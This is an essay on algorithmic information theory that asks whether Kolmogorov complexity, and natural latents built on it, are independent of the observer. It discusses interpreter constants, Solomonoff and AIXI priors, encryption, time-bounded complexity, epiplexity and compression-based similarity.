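Whether the choice of machine matters depends on how long interpreters are. To answer such questions, John Tromp designed a programming language based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function applied to other functions. Each program is a string of bits in which 00 begins a function and 01 applies one term to another. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) uses this language to derive explicit bounds on complexity where most textbooks write only "plus a constant".

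The universal machine for this language, written in the language itself, is 232 bits long. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp also gives an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language with eight instructions. He offers it as an example of an invariance constant and leaves writing an interpreter for this language in Brainfuck as an exercise. A familiar language isn't necessarily compact, since the 232-bit universal machine takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, in C, according to IOCCC, the website of a contest for obscure C programs.

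The table compares these lengths with those of some summaries. The six numbers for a rigid object are 30 bits each, and three give its position and three its orientation.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Energy per site of the simulated gas | 17 |
| Logarithm of 10²⁴, the error from one use of the chain rule on a string of that length | 80 |
| Position and orientation of a rigid object | 180 |
| Universal machine in binary lambda calculus | 232 |
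| Brainfuck interpreter in the same language | 829 |
| Universal machine in C | 5,200 |
| Code shared by human genomes in the earlier example | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the theorem guarantees that Alice can compute her summary of a water bottle's position from Bob's with at most 829 more bits. This guarantee is useless, because she can write out her summary without Bob's in 180 bits. Summaries this short are a problem even for two observers with the same machine, because Tromp's program for the easy half of the chain rule, which combines a description of x with a description of y given x, is 657 bits long.

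The guarantee is strong for the genomes. If each interpreter takes 829 bits, two genomes are enough to limit the disagreement to 3 × 829 = 2,487 bits, about a quarter of one percent of the shared code.

These lengths are only upper bounds, and somebody may find shorter interpreters. The theorem's bound also describes the worst case. Two ordinary machines may well give nearly the same complexity for the position of a bottle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

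A better answer for small summaries is that the interpreter's length counts only once, however many objects the summary describes. Suppose that two records each contain the positions and orientations of the same 10,000 objects, with no pattern among them. The natural latent is then a list of 1.8 million bits, and Alice and Bob can disagree about at most 2,487 of them, apart from the logarithmic terms. Bob's list might leave out about 14 objects completely, or an average of a quarter of a bit per object. A machine with a short interpreter can be badly biased about a few things but not about most things. The theorem doesn't identify those few, however, and they might include a particular bottle that Alice cares about.

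### The search for a preferred machine

If one machine were the right one, the problem would disappear. Müller tried to find it using the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. His machine with s built in needs one bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. A machine that has already read one bit is itself a machine, so feeding in random bits moves the walk from one machine to another. The walk includes only moves that lead to another universal machine. If it settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, averaging over all machines, weighted by those shares, would give every string a complexity that does not depend on the choice of a particular machine.

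The walk never settles, so the weights do not exist. Müller shows this by constructing an infinite series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. At the i-th machine, the next i bits lead back to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise lead to the next machine in the series. Once the walk reaches M₁, its chance of never returning to an ordinary machine is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29.

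Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can make the weights exist. Müller describes sets in which a particular string returns the walk to a fixed machine. The resulting weights depend on the choice of string and machine.

He also has a more general argument, which scrambles the outputs of every machine in the set by the same computable one-to-one rule. I find it hard to see a way around this argument in any version.

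The scrambled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so the scrambled set is an equally good candidate for the natural one. If the set already contains every scrambled version of its machines, as the set of all universal machines does, then every string must have the same probability as infinitely many others, so its probability must be zero. Müller concludes that the constants cannot be removed completely.

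Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that changing the machine can reverse which of two strings is simpler. They looked for agreement by running all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata (rows of cells that update according to their neighbours). They ranked short strings by how often each kind of system produced them, since simple strings should appear more often. They treated a string as equivalent to its reverse and to the string with all its bits flipped.

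The two rankings agreed perfectly for strings of two and three bits. The rank correlation fell to 0.44 at six bits and was about 0.8 for strings of nine to twelve bits. Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that such rankings converge as the experiments grow, and propose calling a model of computation natural if it approximately preserves the resulting order. The correlations are some evidence that small machines rank strings similarly. But the strings are very short, and the theory of natural latents requires differences between lengths, which a ranking doesn't provide. The comparison also depends on someone's choice to count these two families as the small ones.

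Another option is to accept only machines that can simulate some reference machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that someone must still choose the reference machine. Their results also show that a short interpreter doesn't make a machine harmless.

### Does more data settle the disagreement?

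The best defence of program length is that the constant stays fixed while the data grow, and for prediction this can be made precise. Suppose a predictor averages the forecasts of many others and gives predictor i an initial weight of w. A predictor's loss is log 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that predictor i gives it, so its loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most log 1/w. If one machine implies a weight of one in a thousand and another implies one in a million, the bounds are about 10 and 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

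Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" shows what the constant does and does not guarantee. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words imply different colours for emeralds examined after the date. On a machine whose basic instructions include "grue", the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue may be shorter than the hypothesis that they are all green.

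Suppose the switch comes after a million emeralds. Specifying that number takes about 20 bits, so the two machines differ by little more than that on any record of colours. After the switch, an observer with the grue machine will need roughly 20 extra bits to encode the unexpected colours before their predictions recover. No amount of data from before the switch can reveal the mistake. Grue-like machines are a serious problem for predicting the next observation, but they make almost no difference to a summary of a million bits.

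Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff's theory cannot justify a preference for simple hypotheses. He thinks its notion of simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that computable methods can capture the patterns in the data. This assumption is the same for every universal machine, and the choice among machines only adds a bias of limited size.

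The guarantee about total loss applies to predictors that no physical mind can implement. *Solomonoff induction* gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

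*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) argues that the obvious reply, that real minds only approximate the ideal, conflicts with the defence from growing data. Ideal predictors that start from different machines converge as data accumulate, but they are not computable, and their computable approximations do not always converge. People evidently do converge on many subjects, but the invariance theorem does not guarantee that they will.

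Agents that choose what to observe face a further problem. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any computable policy, even a foolish one, they construct a prior that puts almost all its weight on a particular world. That world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

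As long as the agent obeys, this punishing world and the ordinary alternatives predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. If the threshold in the construction is 1/1,024, the agent will keep to the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above about a thousandth of the maximum. An agent whose policy correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence will stick to it, even though random guessing would do better.

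The machine behind this prior needs only 10 bits to simulate the ordinary one. Simulating it on the ordinary machine takes roughly the length of a universal machine plus descriptions of the policy and the threshold, which are short if the policy is something like "do nothing". So requiring short interpreters would not rule out this machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to agents whose class of environments doesn't include their own averaged prediction.

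So even with more data, two agents may not converge on the same abstractions if their machines lead them to collect different data. An agent that never opens a box will never have strings describing its contents. The remedy is for an agent to explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that approaches the best achievable reward on average whichever machine it uses, but they warn that it has to take actions it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous.

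### Where a machine's bias comes from

A machine with s wired in looks less threatening once we ask how s got there. Given an interpreter for V, a program for V works on U at no extra cost. So K_V(x) is at least K_U(x|V), up to a small constant, and it follows that

K_V(x) ≥ K_U(x) − I(x:V)

to logarithmic precision. A machine can shorten the description of an object only by as much as the machine and the object share information. Under Levin's independence postulate, a machine that has had no causal contact with the object, direct or indirect, shares almost nothing with it. A million bits wired in at random would be useless for describing real drinks or genomes.

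If the wired-in bits help, they came from the world, through learning, design or evolution. Babies who expect the world to contain apples would be an example. The bias is then background information, and another observer could acquire it from the same source. This dependence on the observer is much less arbitrary than the invariance theorem alone allows.

The argument limits how much a machine can shorten descriptions, but not how much it can lengthen them. On a machine where every program begins with the same b bits, any two objects appear to share b more bits than they do on U. An observer could detect these extra bits by comparing objects that ought to be unrelated, and then subtract them.

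Defenders can also argue that physically real minds probably differ little as machines. This is plausible for two people, whose brains develop from nearly the same genome, but harder to assess for the different kinds of mind that the natural abstraction hypothesis is about. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits. If even one ten-thousandth of that described how a brain learns, an interpreter for human minds might need 600,000 bits, far more than Tromp's. Nobody has measured such a constant, so the claim that it is small is a guess.

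### Turning the world into strings

Someone has to encode an object as a string before either machine can measure its complexity. In Müller's example of a box of gas, one person might list all the positions and then all the velocities, while another gives both for each particle in turn. If both encodings are one-to-one and computable, a computable rule converts one into the other, and the complexity of the whole gas changes by at most the length of that rule. Choosing an encoding is in this respect like choosing a machine, and the same theorem limits its effect.

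The limit doesn't apply to what the parts of the gas share, because a rule that mixes the parts can change that completely. For example, suppose one string is r followed by a and another is r followed by b, where r, a and b are random blocks of a million bits. The strings share r. Flipping each bit of the second r where the first r has a 1 turns the second r into a row of zeros, so the new strings share nothing. This rule takes perhaps a few dozen bits to state, and applying it twice restores the original pair, so the complexity of the pair barely changes even though the strings lose a million bits of shared information.

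Physicists often use recodings like this. The positions of two atoms in a molecule share most of their leading digits, whereas the molecule's midpoint and the atoms' separation share nothing. If the pieces have to be regions of space, the world rules out such mixtures but doesn't determine which regions to use.

In *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics*, Petersen tries to derive the pieces from program length itself. His toy world is a ring of about a million cells, each filled or empty. A stretch of cells counts as a composite object if it meets three conditions.

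- It has a program shorter than a literal list of its cells.
- No division into smaller stretches gives separate programs whose total length is the same or less.
- No larger stretch that contains it has a complexity as low or lower.

A row of 10,000 filled cells is an object. If the first 10,000 digits of π come right after it, the combination is not an object, because describing the two parts together is no shorter than describing them separately. Petersen compares the combination to "my desk plus the Eiffel tower". Half of the filled row isn't an object either, since the whole row is about as simple as its half. Objects can also overlap, as two streets do at a crossing. The first 11,806 binary digits of π end in sixteen identical digits, and if many more copies of that digit follow, those sixteen belong both to π and to the uniform row.

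This captures much of what people mean by an object, but it relies on differences in complexity too small for the invariance theorem to guarantee across machines. Petersen notes that the number 1,000 takes a few bits less to write than 10,000, so a short piece of a row is strictly simpler than the whole row and escapes the third condition. He doesn't think this is a deep problem, and suggests allowing a small tolerance. But interpreters are hundreds of bits long, so whether a piece of a row counts as an object could easily depend on the machine. Petersen assumes the simplest universal machine, by whatever measure of simplicity one chooses, which brings back the search for a preferred machine.

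His conditions also treat repetition differently than natural latents do. Suppose a random block of 1,000 cells occurs twice, with unrelated random cells in between. Under his conditions, neither copy is an object, because neither can be compressed. The object is roughly the entire stretch from the start of the first copy to the end of the second. For Wentworth and Lorell, the block would be the summary, but only after someone had separated the two copies.

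Daniel C, who researches how to identify the concepts inside an agent's model of the world, looks for the pieces in models instead. In a dialogue, Daniel C starts from the many hypotheses that fit an agent's observations so far. A concept worth identifying should survive when the agent changes its theory, as the concept of a strawberry survived the discovery of fundamental particles. It should therefore consist of information that a wide range of likely hypotheses share. How likely a hypothesis is depends on program length, and so, to some extent, on the machine.

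Alfred Harwood, another participant, objects that theories may not overlap in this way. Someone who has learned modern physics still moves a chair using naive ideas about pushing, but perhaps only because the old ideas are an approximation that takes less work. The new theory may contain quite different concepts. Daniel C replies that describing how a new theory differs from an old one is often much shorter than specifying the new one from scratch, and gives the example of reaching quantum mechanics by replacing the functions of classical mechanics with operators. In terms of program length, this means that the theories share a lot of information, though the shared part doesn't necessarily contain anything like the concept of a chair.

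Daniel C also wrote the December 2025 follow-up, which compresses several agents' models together and requires the total length of the parts to equal the models' joint complexity. This requirement cannot determine the parts by itself, because one can put every model into a single part and let each agent select its own predictions from the output. Apart from the few bits for the selection, this is as short as any other construction. Putting all the drinks into the summary satisfies mediation in the same way.

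A version of the redundancy condition would exclude it by requiring that a short program can recover each shared part from every model that uses it. But if two agents both know about strawberries and chairs, a single part that covers both still passes. It fails only when a third agent joins who knows about strawberries but has never come across a chair. The boundaries between concepts then depend on which agents are in the collection and what each happens not to know.

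## An encrypted copy: shared information that no feasible computation finds

Two agents who use the same reference machine and divide the world into the same strings may still disagree, because one may not notice what the strings share. In an example from Janzing and Schölkopf, a text and its encrypted copy share nearly all their information, but almost anyone without the key would think them unrelated.

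Let x be a patternless text of a million bits, and let k be a random key of 256 bits. A cipher combines them into a ciphertext y, also a million bits long, and anyone with the key can quickly turn y back into x. The amount of information that x and y share follows from the definitions, to logarithmic precision.

1. A short program that contains the key computes x from y, so K(x|y) is at most 256. I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y) is therefore at least 999,744 bits.
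2. Given both x and y, a program can try every key until one fits, so the pair determines the key. K(x,y) is therefore K(x) + K(k) = 1,000,256.
3. K(y) is at most 1,000,000, so I(x:y) is at most 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,256 = 999,744 bits.

The text is a natural latent of the pair with a slack of 256 bits. It mediates perfectly, and someone who has only y needs just the key to recover it.

Janzing and Schölkopf assume a cipher so strong that, without the key, no efficient method can tell the encryption of a known text from a random string. Cryptographers believe such ciphers exist, but nobody has proved it. Trying every key would reveal the connection between the text and its encryption, but there are 2²⁵⁶ keys. A machine trying one key per Planck time since the universe began would have tried fewer than one in nine quadrillion of them.

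If the key were instead a million random bits used to flip bits of the text, x and y would share no information. The two cases differ by 999,744 bits as measured by K, but an observer without the key cannot tell them apart.

As shown earlier, observers with similar background knowledge nearly agree on what the objects share, but they can differ greatly in what they can find. Here, an observer who knows the 256-bit key finds almost a million shared bits; without it, the observer finds none.

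### Why no program computes K

Given enough time, a program could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys, but a short proof shows that no program can compute K for every string, even with unlimited time.

Suppose that a program of 10,000 bits computed K(x) for every x. We could write another program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. Besides the 10,000 bits for computing K, the new program needs about 20 bits for the number one million and perhaps 1,000 bits of instructions. So a program of about 11,000 bits prints a string that has no program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer, the same argument would work with a larger number in place of one million.

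Chaitin applied the same idea to proofs. If a formal system proved that a particular string's complexity exceeded a large number L, a program shorter than L bits could search through all the proofs, find the first such statement and print its string, which would contradict the statement. Every formal system therefore has a limit L, and it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So although nearly every million-bit text is almost incompressible, nobody can prove this of a particular one.

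We can approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But we never know when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may print x later.

Mutual information is harder to estimate because it adds two complexities and subtracts a third. For the text and its ciphertext, the first estimates are a million bits for each string and two million for the pair, which gives zero shared bits. If the search ever finds the key, the estimate for the pair drops to 1,000,256 bits and the estimated shared information rises to 999,744. For two copies of the first million digits of π, the first estimate is too high. Until the search finds the program for π, each copy and the pair all seem to need a million bits, so the copies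 appear to share a million bits. The true figure is about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead.

No procedure, however clever, can reliably approach I(x:y) from one side. Such a procedure would give ever better lower bounds on K, and we could use those bounds to repeat the search for a complex string. Errors of logarithmic size don't affect this argument.

1. Two copies of a string v share K(v) bits. Estimates of I(v:v) that approached it from below would therefore be lower bounds that approach K(v).
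2. For estimates from above, let v have n bits, let u be a random string of n bits, and let w be u with its bits flipped wherever v has a 1. For nearly every u, K(u) and K(w) are both about n. The pair u, w determines v, so K(u,w) is n + K(v), and I(u:w) is n − K(v).
3. Run the estimates of I(u:w) for every u of n bits. Once most of them have fallen below n − L, some typical u must be among them, so K(v) is at least about L. These values of L are again lower bounds that approach K(v).

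Janzing and Schölkopf point out that the situation is worse than in statistics. A statistician can never be sure that two variables are independent, but a strong correlation in a large sample is good evidence that they are dependent. With strings, even a simple program that computes x from y doesn't establish that x and y share much information, because x may have a short description that nobody has noticed.

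### A definite quantity that minds may not find

It seems that a quantity can be a fact about the world even if nobody can compute it. Once we fix the machine, K(x) is a definite number, just as a given program either halts or doesn't, although no general method can determine which. The definition doesn't refer to anyone's knowledge or ability, so incomputability alone does not make K(x) depend on the observer.

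The more serious objection is that a mind cannot converge on a summary it cannot find. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a prediction about minds, but the uniqueness theorem applies only to agents who have already found natural latents. Suppose two agents see the text and the ciphertext, but only one has the key. That agent uses the text as the summary, while the other reasonably concludes that the strings have nothing in common. Although each agent does as well as it can, their summaries differ by a million bits.

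A defender can reply that the impossibility proof rules out only programs that work for every string. A mind only has to handle the strings in its world, and these may have structure that is easy to find. This is a good reply to the problem of finding summaries, but checking them is still a problem.

An agent can confirm the redundancy condition for a natural latent by producing a short program that recovers the summary from each piece. To confirm the mediation condition, it would have to prove that no much shorter description of all the pieces exists, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs for long strings. The agent can therefore know that everything in its summary is shared without knowing whether the summary is complete. It may later find a shorter joint description that reveals shared information the summary missed.

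### Limiting the running time

One remedy is to replace K(x) with the time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Kolmogorov proposed it in the 1965 paper that introduced K. It is computable because we can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps and take the shortest one that prints x.

For a string of a million bits, though, that means running about 2^1,000,000 programs, and a much faster method probably doesn't exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for a noticeable fraction of strings, where t is a polynomial in the string's length, if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert except with negligible probability. Secure encryption with a shared key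 requires one-way functions, so if the ciphertext is secure, no efficient algorithm computes Kᵗ correctly for nearly all strings.

A low enough time limit does exclude some unhelpful summaries, such as the short seed of the simulated gas, because computing a region from the seed takes about a trillion steps.

The time-bounded version of mutual information between the text and the ciphertext is still 999,744 bits. A program that contains the text and the key prints both strings almost at once, so Kᵗ(x,y) is still about 1,000,256. Kᵗ limits how long a program may run but not how long it takes to find the program, and an observer without the key could easily run the right program but has no feasible way to find it.

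### Symmetry of information and one-way functions

A time limit also undermines the mathematics behind natural latents. Without a limit, knowing x shortens the description of y by as many bits as knowing y shortens the description of x. Let f be a one-way function that maps the strings of 1,000 bits one-to-one onto themselves, let x be a random string, and let y = f(x). Given x, a fast program computes y, which saves all 1,000 bits of y. With unlimited time, a short program can also compute x from y by trying every x until f(x) equals y.

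With a time limit, computing x from y takes extra information. Suppose a program of h bits quickly computes x from y. An attacker who guessed the program at random would be right with probability 2⁻ʰ. If no feasible attack on f succeeds with a probability above 2⁻²⁰⁰, then h must be at least about 200 for a typical x. So knowing y shortens the description of x by at most about 800 bits, while knowing x shortens the description of y by 1,000. The chain rule also fails by at least about 200 bits, because describing x and then y takes 1,000 bits, while describing y and then x takes at least about 1,200.

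The argument also works in reverse. If the chain rule held under the time limit for strings of n bits, some program of about c·log n bits would turn y into x, for some constant c. There are only about nᶜ programs of that length. An attacker could run them all and apply f to each output to see which gives y, so f would not be one-way. In *On Symmetry of Information and Polynomial Time Invertibility*, Longpré and Watanabe (1995) proved that if symmetry of information holds for time-bounded complexity, one-way functions do not exist. Longpré and Mocas had published a similar result two years earlier and asked whether the converse holds.

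Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficient sampling procedure produces pairs of strings that violate symmetry of information noticeably often. Their measure of complexity uses programs that share a random string. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves the same equivalence for programs that generate their own random bits.

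Hirahara and colleagues also show that if slightly longer computations could invert every candidate one-way function, then for most strings that an efficient procedure produces, the shortest fast program would be hardly longer than the shortest program of any kind. The theory of natural latents would then lose little from a time limit. But cryptography would be impossible, and most cryptographers don't think all these functions can be inverted so easily.

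Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, describe what is known without assumptions. Nobody has proved that symmetry fails for programs that run in polynomial time, and a proof would settle long-standing open problems. Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry fails for Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length instead of setting a fixed time limit. A recent proof extends this result to randomised programs.

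Goldberg and colleagues also study programs that may guess. Such a program describes x if at least one sequence of guesses leads to x and every other sequence leads to x or to a failure message. It can recover x from f(x) by guessing x and checking the guess, so one-way functions no longer cause an asymmetry. They prove that symmetry holds on average for randomised versions of this measure, but give evidence that it fails for some pairs. In the example of f, the difficulty therefore comes entirely from searching for x, since checking a candidate is easy.

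### Where the uniqueness proof breaks

The proof in *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* uses both halves of the chain rule. The easy half is that a description of x followed by a description of y given x describes the pair. This still holds under a time limit if a few extra steps are allowed. The hard half is that no description of the pair is much shorter, which fails under a time limit if one-way functions exist.

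- Turning mediation into a graph needs only the easy half. The same is true of the dangly bit lemma, which attaches a copy of a string to anything that nearly determines it.
- Turning redundancy into a graph needs the hard half. The proof relies on a string nearly determining its own shortest programs. If x = f(s) for a random s, then s together with the code for f is nearly a shortest program for x, and finding it from x means inverting f.
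- Re-rooting needs the hard half, since it replaces a description of x followed by y with one of y followed by x.
- Marginalisation needs it in its last step, to show that the shortened chain still accounts for the joint complexity.

We could repair the redundancy step by assuming directly that a short, fast program recovers the summary from each piece, but the theorem would still fail, as an example with idealised one-way functions shows. Let f and g be unrelated one-way functions, each one-to-one on strings of 1,000 bits. Choose a random z, and let x₁ and x₂ be the strings with f(x₁) = z and g(x₂) = z.

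1. A short, fast program computes z from x₁, and another computes it from x₂, so z satisfies redundancy.
2. Suppose that f and g are as hard to invert as possible. Then x₁ is almost no help in producing x₂ quickly, and the shortest fast description of the pair takes nearly 2,000 bits. Separate descriptions also take 2,000 bits, so the empty string satisfies mediation.
3. The theorem would then imply that a short, fast program computes z from the empty string. But z is a random string of 1,000 bits, so no such program exists.

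Without the time limit, the pair takes only 1,000 bits to describe, the empty string fails mediation, and z is the natural latent. With the limit, one agent may keep z while another keeps nothing. The example is contrived, because an efficient process could hardly produce x₁ and x₂ without inverting f or g. So a weaker theorem might still hold for strings that efficient processes produce, but it would need a different proof.

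The reviewer of the bar post wondered whether the result would also hold for the reviewer's own efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity. The hard half of the chain rule would be the first thing to check. A measure based on time-limited programs would have the same problem with one-way functions, but another kind of measure might avoid it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of structure designed for observers with limited computing power. Like Kolmogorov's description of a string by a set and a position in it, theirs has two parts, but the model is a probability distribution. They consider every program P that can both draw samples from its distribution and calculate the probability of any given outcome within T steps. For a random variable X, let P* be the program that minimises

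|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits that it still takes to specify X. The *epiplexity* of X is the length of P*, and its *time-bounded entropy* is the remaining average. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with budget T can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures whatever looks random to that observer.

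A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant. By these measures, the output is therefore noise, which is how it looks to anyone without the seed. They note that Kᵗ cannot classify the output as noise, because the generator and the seed make up a short, fast program for it.

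But the result depends on averaging over all possible seeds. If X always equals one particular output, as it would in a deterministic world, P can contain the seed, and a program of 256 bits plus a fixed overhead assigns probability 1 to the string. The noise then disappears, as it did for Kᵗ. In the theorem, P is fixed before the seed is drawn, so it can't contain the seed. Epiplexity therefore handles pseudorandom data correctly only by bringing back the probability distribution that Kolmogorov complexity was supposed to replace.

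To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss at each training step exceeds the final loss, which roughly measures how much the network has learned. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and relies on a symmetry of information that fails under a time limit. The other method, which is slower, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify that data to the student. The first method typically gives values several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

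In one experiment, the networks had to predict the state of an elementary cellular automaton with 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | High | Low |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, so K barely distinguishes between them. They differ in what a network can learn about their results with limited computation.

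Another experiment changed only the order of the data. One network was trained on the moves of chess games followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. The final position is easy to compute from the moves, but working backwards is hard. With enough computation, the position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the network that had learned from that order was about as good at chess puzzles as the other and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. This fits the idea that the network learned more about chess positions from the harder task, but one comparison doesn't establish that higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

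Finzi and colleagues also compared natural datasets. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable to the network.

### Is the time limit the observer's choice?

Theorists usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time. This definition doesn't depend on which computer one uses, because ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But it is meaningful only for problems whose inputs can grow without limit. The actual world contains particular strings of particular lengths, and breaking a 256-bit key takes a fixed number of steps, which is within some polynomial. Defining feasibility for a single world therefore requires a specific limit on the number of steps.

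No result like the invariance theorem bounds the effect of the time limit on Kᵗ. Changing the limit can change Kᵗ by almost the whole length of the string, because a short program that prints the string may finish within one limit but not another.

Physics limits how much computation any mind can do, so no mind will search 2²⁵⁶ keys, whatever it is made of. Finzi and colleagues similarly suggest that simulating the basic laws of physics might be the shortest way to describe natural data, but that the simulation would probably take more computation than any physically realizable observer has.

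The regions of the expanding gas share an enormous amount of information that the temperature leaves out, and the ceiling helps with this problem. An observer could uncover that information by recording the state of every atom and running the law backwards. Each atom in a litre of helium collides roughly 10¹⁰ times a second, so undoing one second of motion means reversing about 10³² collisions. Even at one operation per collision, that is ten million times the largest budget that Finzi and colleagues consider, the 10²⁵ operations it took to train a large language model. For any observer who cannot do much better, the temperature effectively mediates between the regions. So limited computing power is an obstacle to natural abstractions, but it may also be one of the reasons they are useful.

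Below the ceiling, minds have very different budgets, which can lead to different summaries. Finzi and colleagues trained two kinds of network on rule 54. One predicted the final state directly and seemed to learn more about the moving patterns as its budget grew. The other could work through the intermediate states. Above a certain budget, this second kind gave the shorter description, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

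An observer whose computing budget is below that threshold would describe the world in terms of moving patterns, while one above it would describe the same world by a rule for single cells. The second observer could learn the patterns too, because any program that runs within the smaller budget also runs within the larger one, but wouldn't need them to predict what happens next.

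## Genomes and images: file compressors in place of shortest programs

A file compressor such as gzip runs in seconds but detects only a few kinds of pattern, mainly repeated stretches of text. If we replace K(x) with the size of the compressed file, C(x), we get a number that anyone can compute. Researchers have used compressed file sizes since the early 2000s, mostly to measure how similar two objects are.

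### From program length to file size

Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define the distance between two strings as the length of the shortest program that turns x into y and also turns y into x. If x and y are unrelated random strings of the same length, one program can do both, because the bit flips that turn x into y also turn y back into x. In general, they prove that the program needs only as many bits as the harder direction requires, up to a logarithmic term. The *information distance* is therefore

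max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

Nine thousand differences are a lot between two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 letters, but very few between two nuclear genomes of three billion. To account for size, one divides the distance by max{K(x), K(y)}. By the chain rule, the result is

1 − I(x:y) / max{K(x), K(y)}

which is near 0 for identical strings and near 1 for unrelated ones. For both the line and the point and the two overlapping strings, it is 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, although only the overlapping strings have a natural latent.

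No program can compute this normalized distance, and *Compression-based Similarity* (2011) notes that none can even approach it reliably from one side. The *normalized compression distance*, or NCD, replaces each K with a compressed file size, where xy is the two files joined together:

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) illustrates the formula with three short strings. Suppose "ababa" and "babab" each compress to 4 bytes and "abcefg" compresses to 5. The first two compress together to 5 bytes because they repeat the same pattern, so their NCD is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. "ababa" and "abcefg" compress together to 8 bytes, so their NCD is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

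The result also depends on how the compressor works. For example, gzip usually looks for repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes. Suppose we compare a file of 100 kilobytes of random bytes with an exact copy. The copy of each passage comes 100 kilobytes after the original, so gzip finds no match, and the NCD of two identical files is about 1.

### Chain letters and mammals

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tried the idea on 33 versions of a chain letter from 1980 to 1995, each about 2,000 characters long. People had photocopied the letters until they were barely legible and then retyped them, adding new errors. Bennett, Li and Ma compressed the letters singly and in pairs with GenCompress, a program designed for genomes. They measured the relatedness of two letters by the number of bytes saved by compressing them together, divided by the compressed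 size of the pair, and built a family tree from the results.

Multiple alignment, a standard method in genetics, did worse. It matches passages only if they come in the same order, and two of the letters had rearranged sentences. Even without those two, it grouped three letters together mainly because they were short and so had few differences.

The tree from compression nearly always grouped letters with the same feature. In the older letters a general "lost his life", while in later ones he "lost his wife", and "his death" changed to "her death" to match. Only 14 letters had dates, so there was little independent evidence to check the tree against. The two oldest of these were in the tree's oldest group, but Bennett and colleagues had put the root near one of them because of its age.

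One letter combined a recent story about a car with details otherwise found only in much older letters. Its writer had probably copied from two letters, and a family tree cannot represent a letter with two sources. As with the drinks in the bar, each branch of the tree can have its own natural latent only if the text common to all the letters counts as background information.

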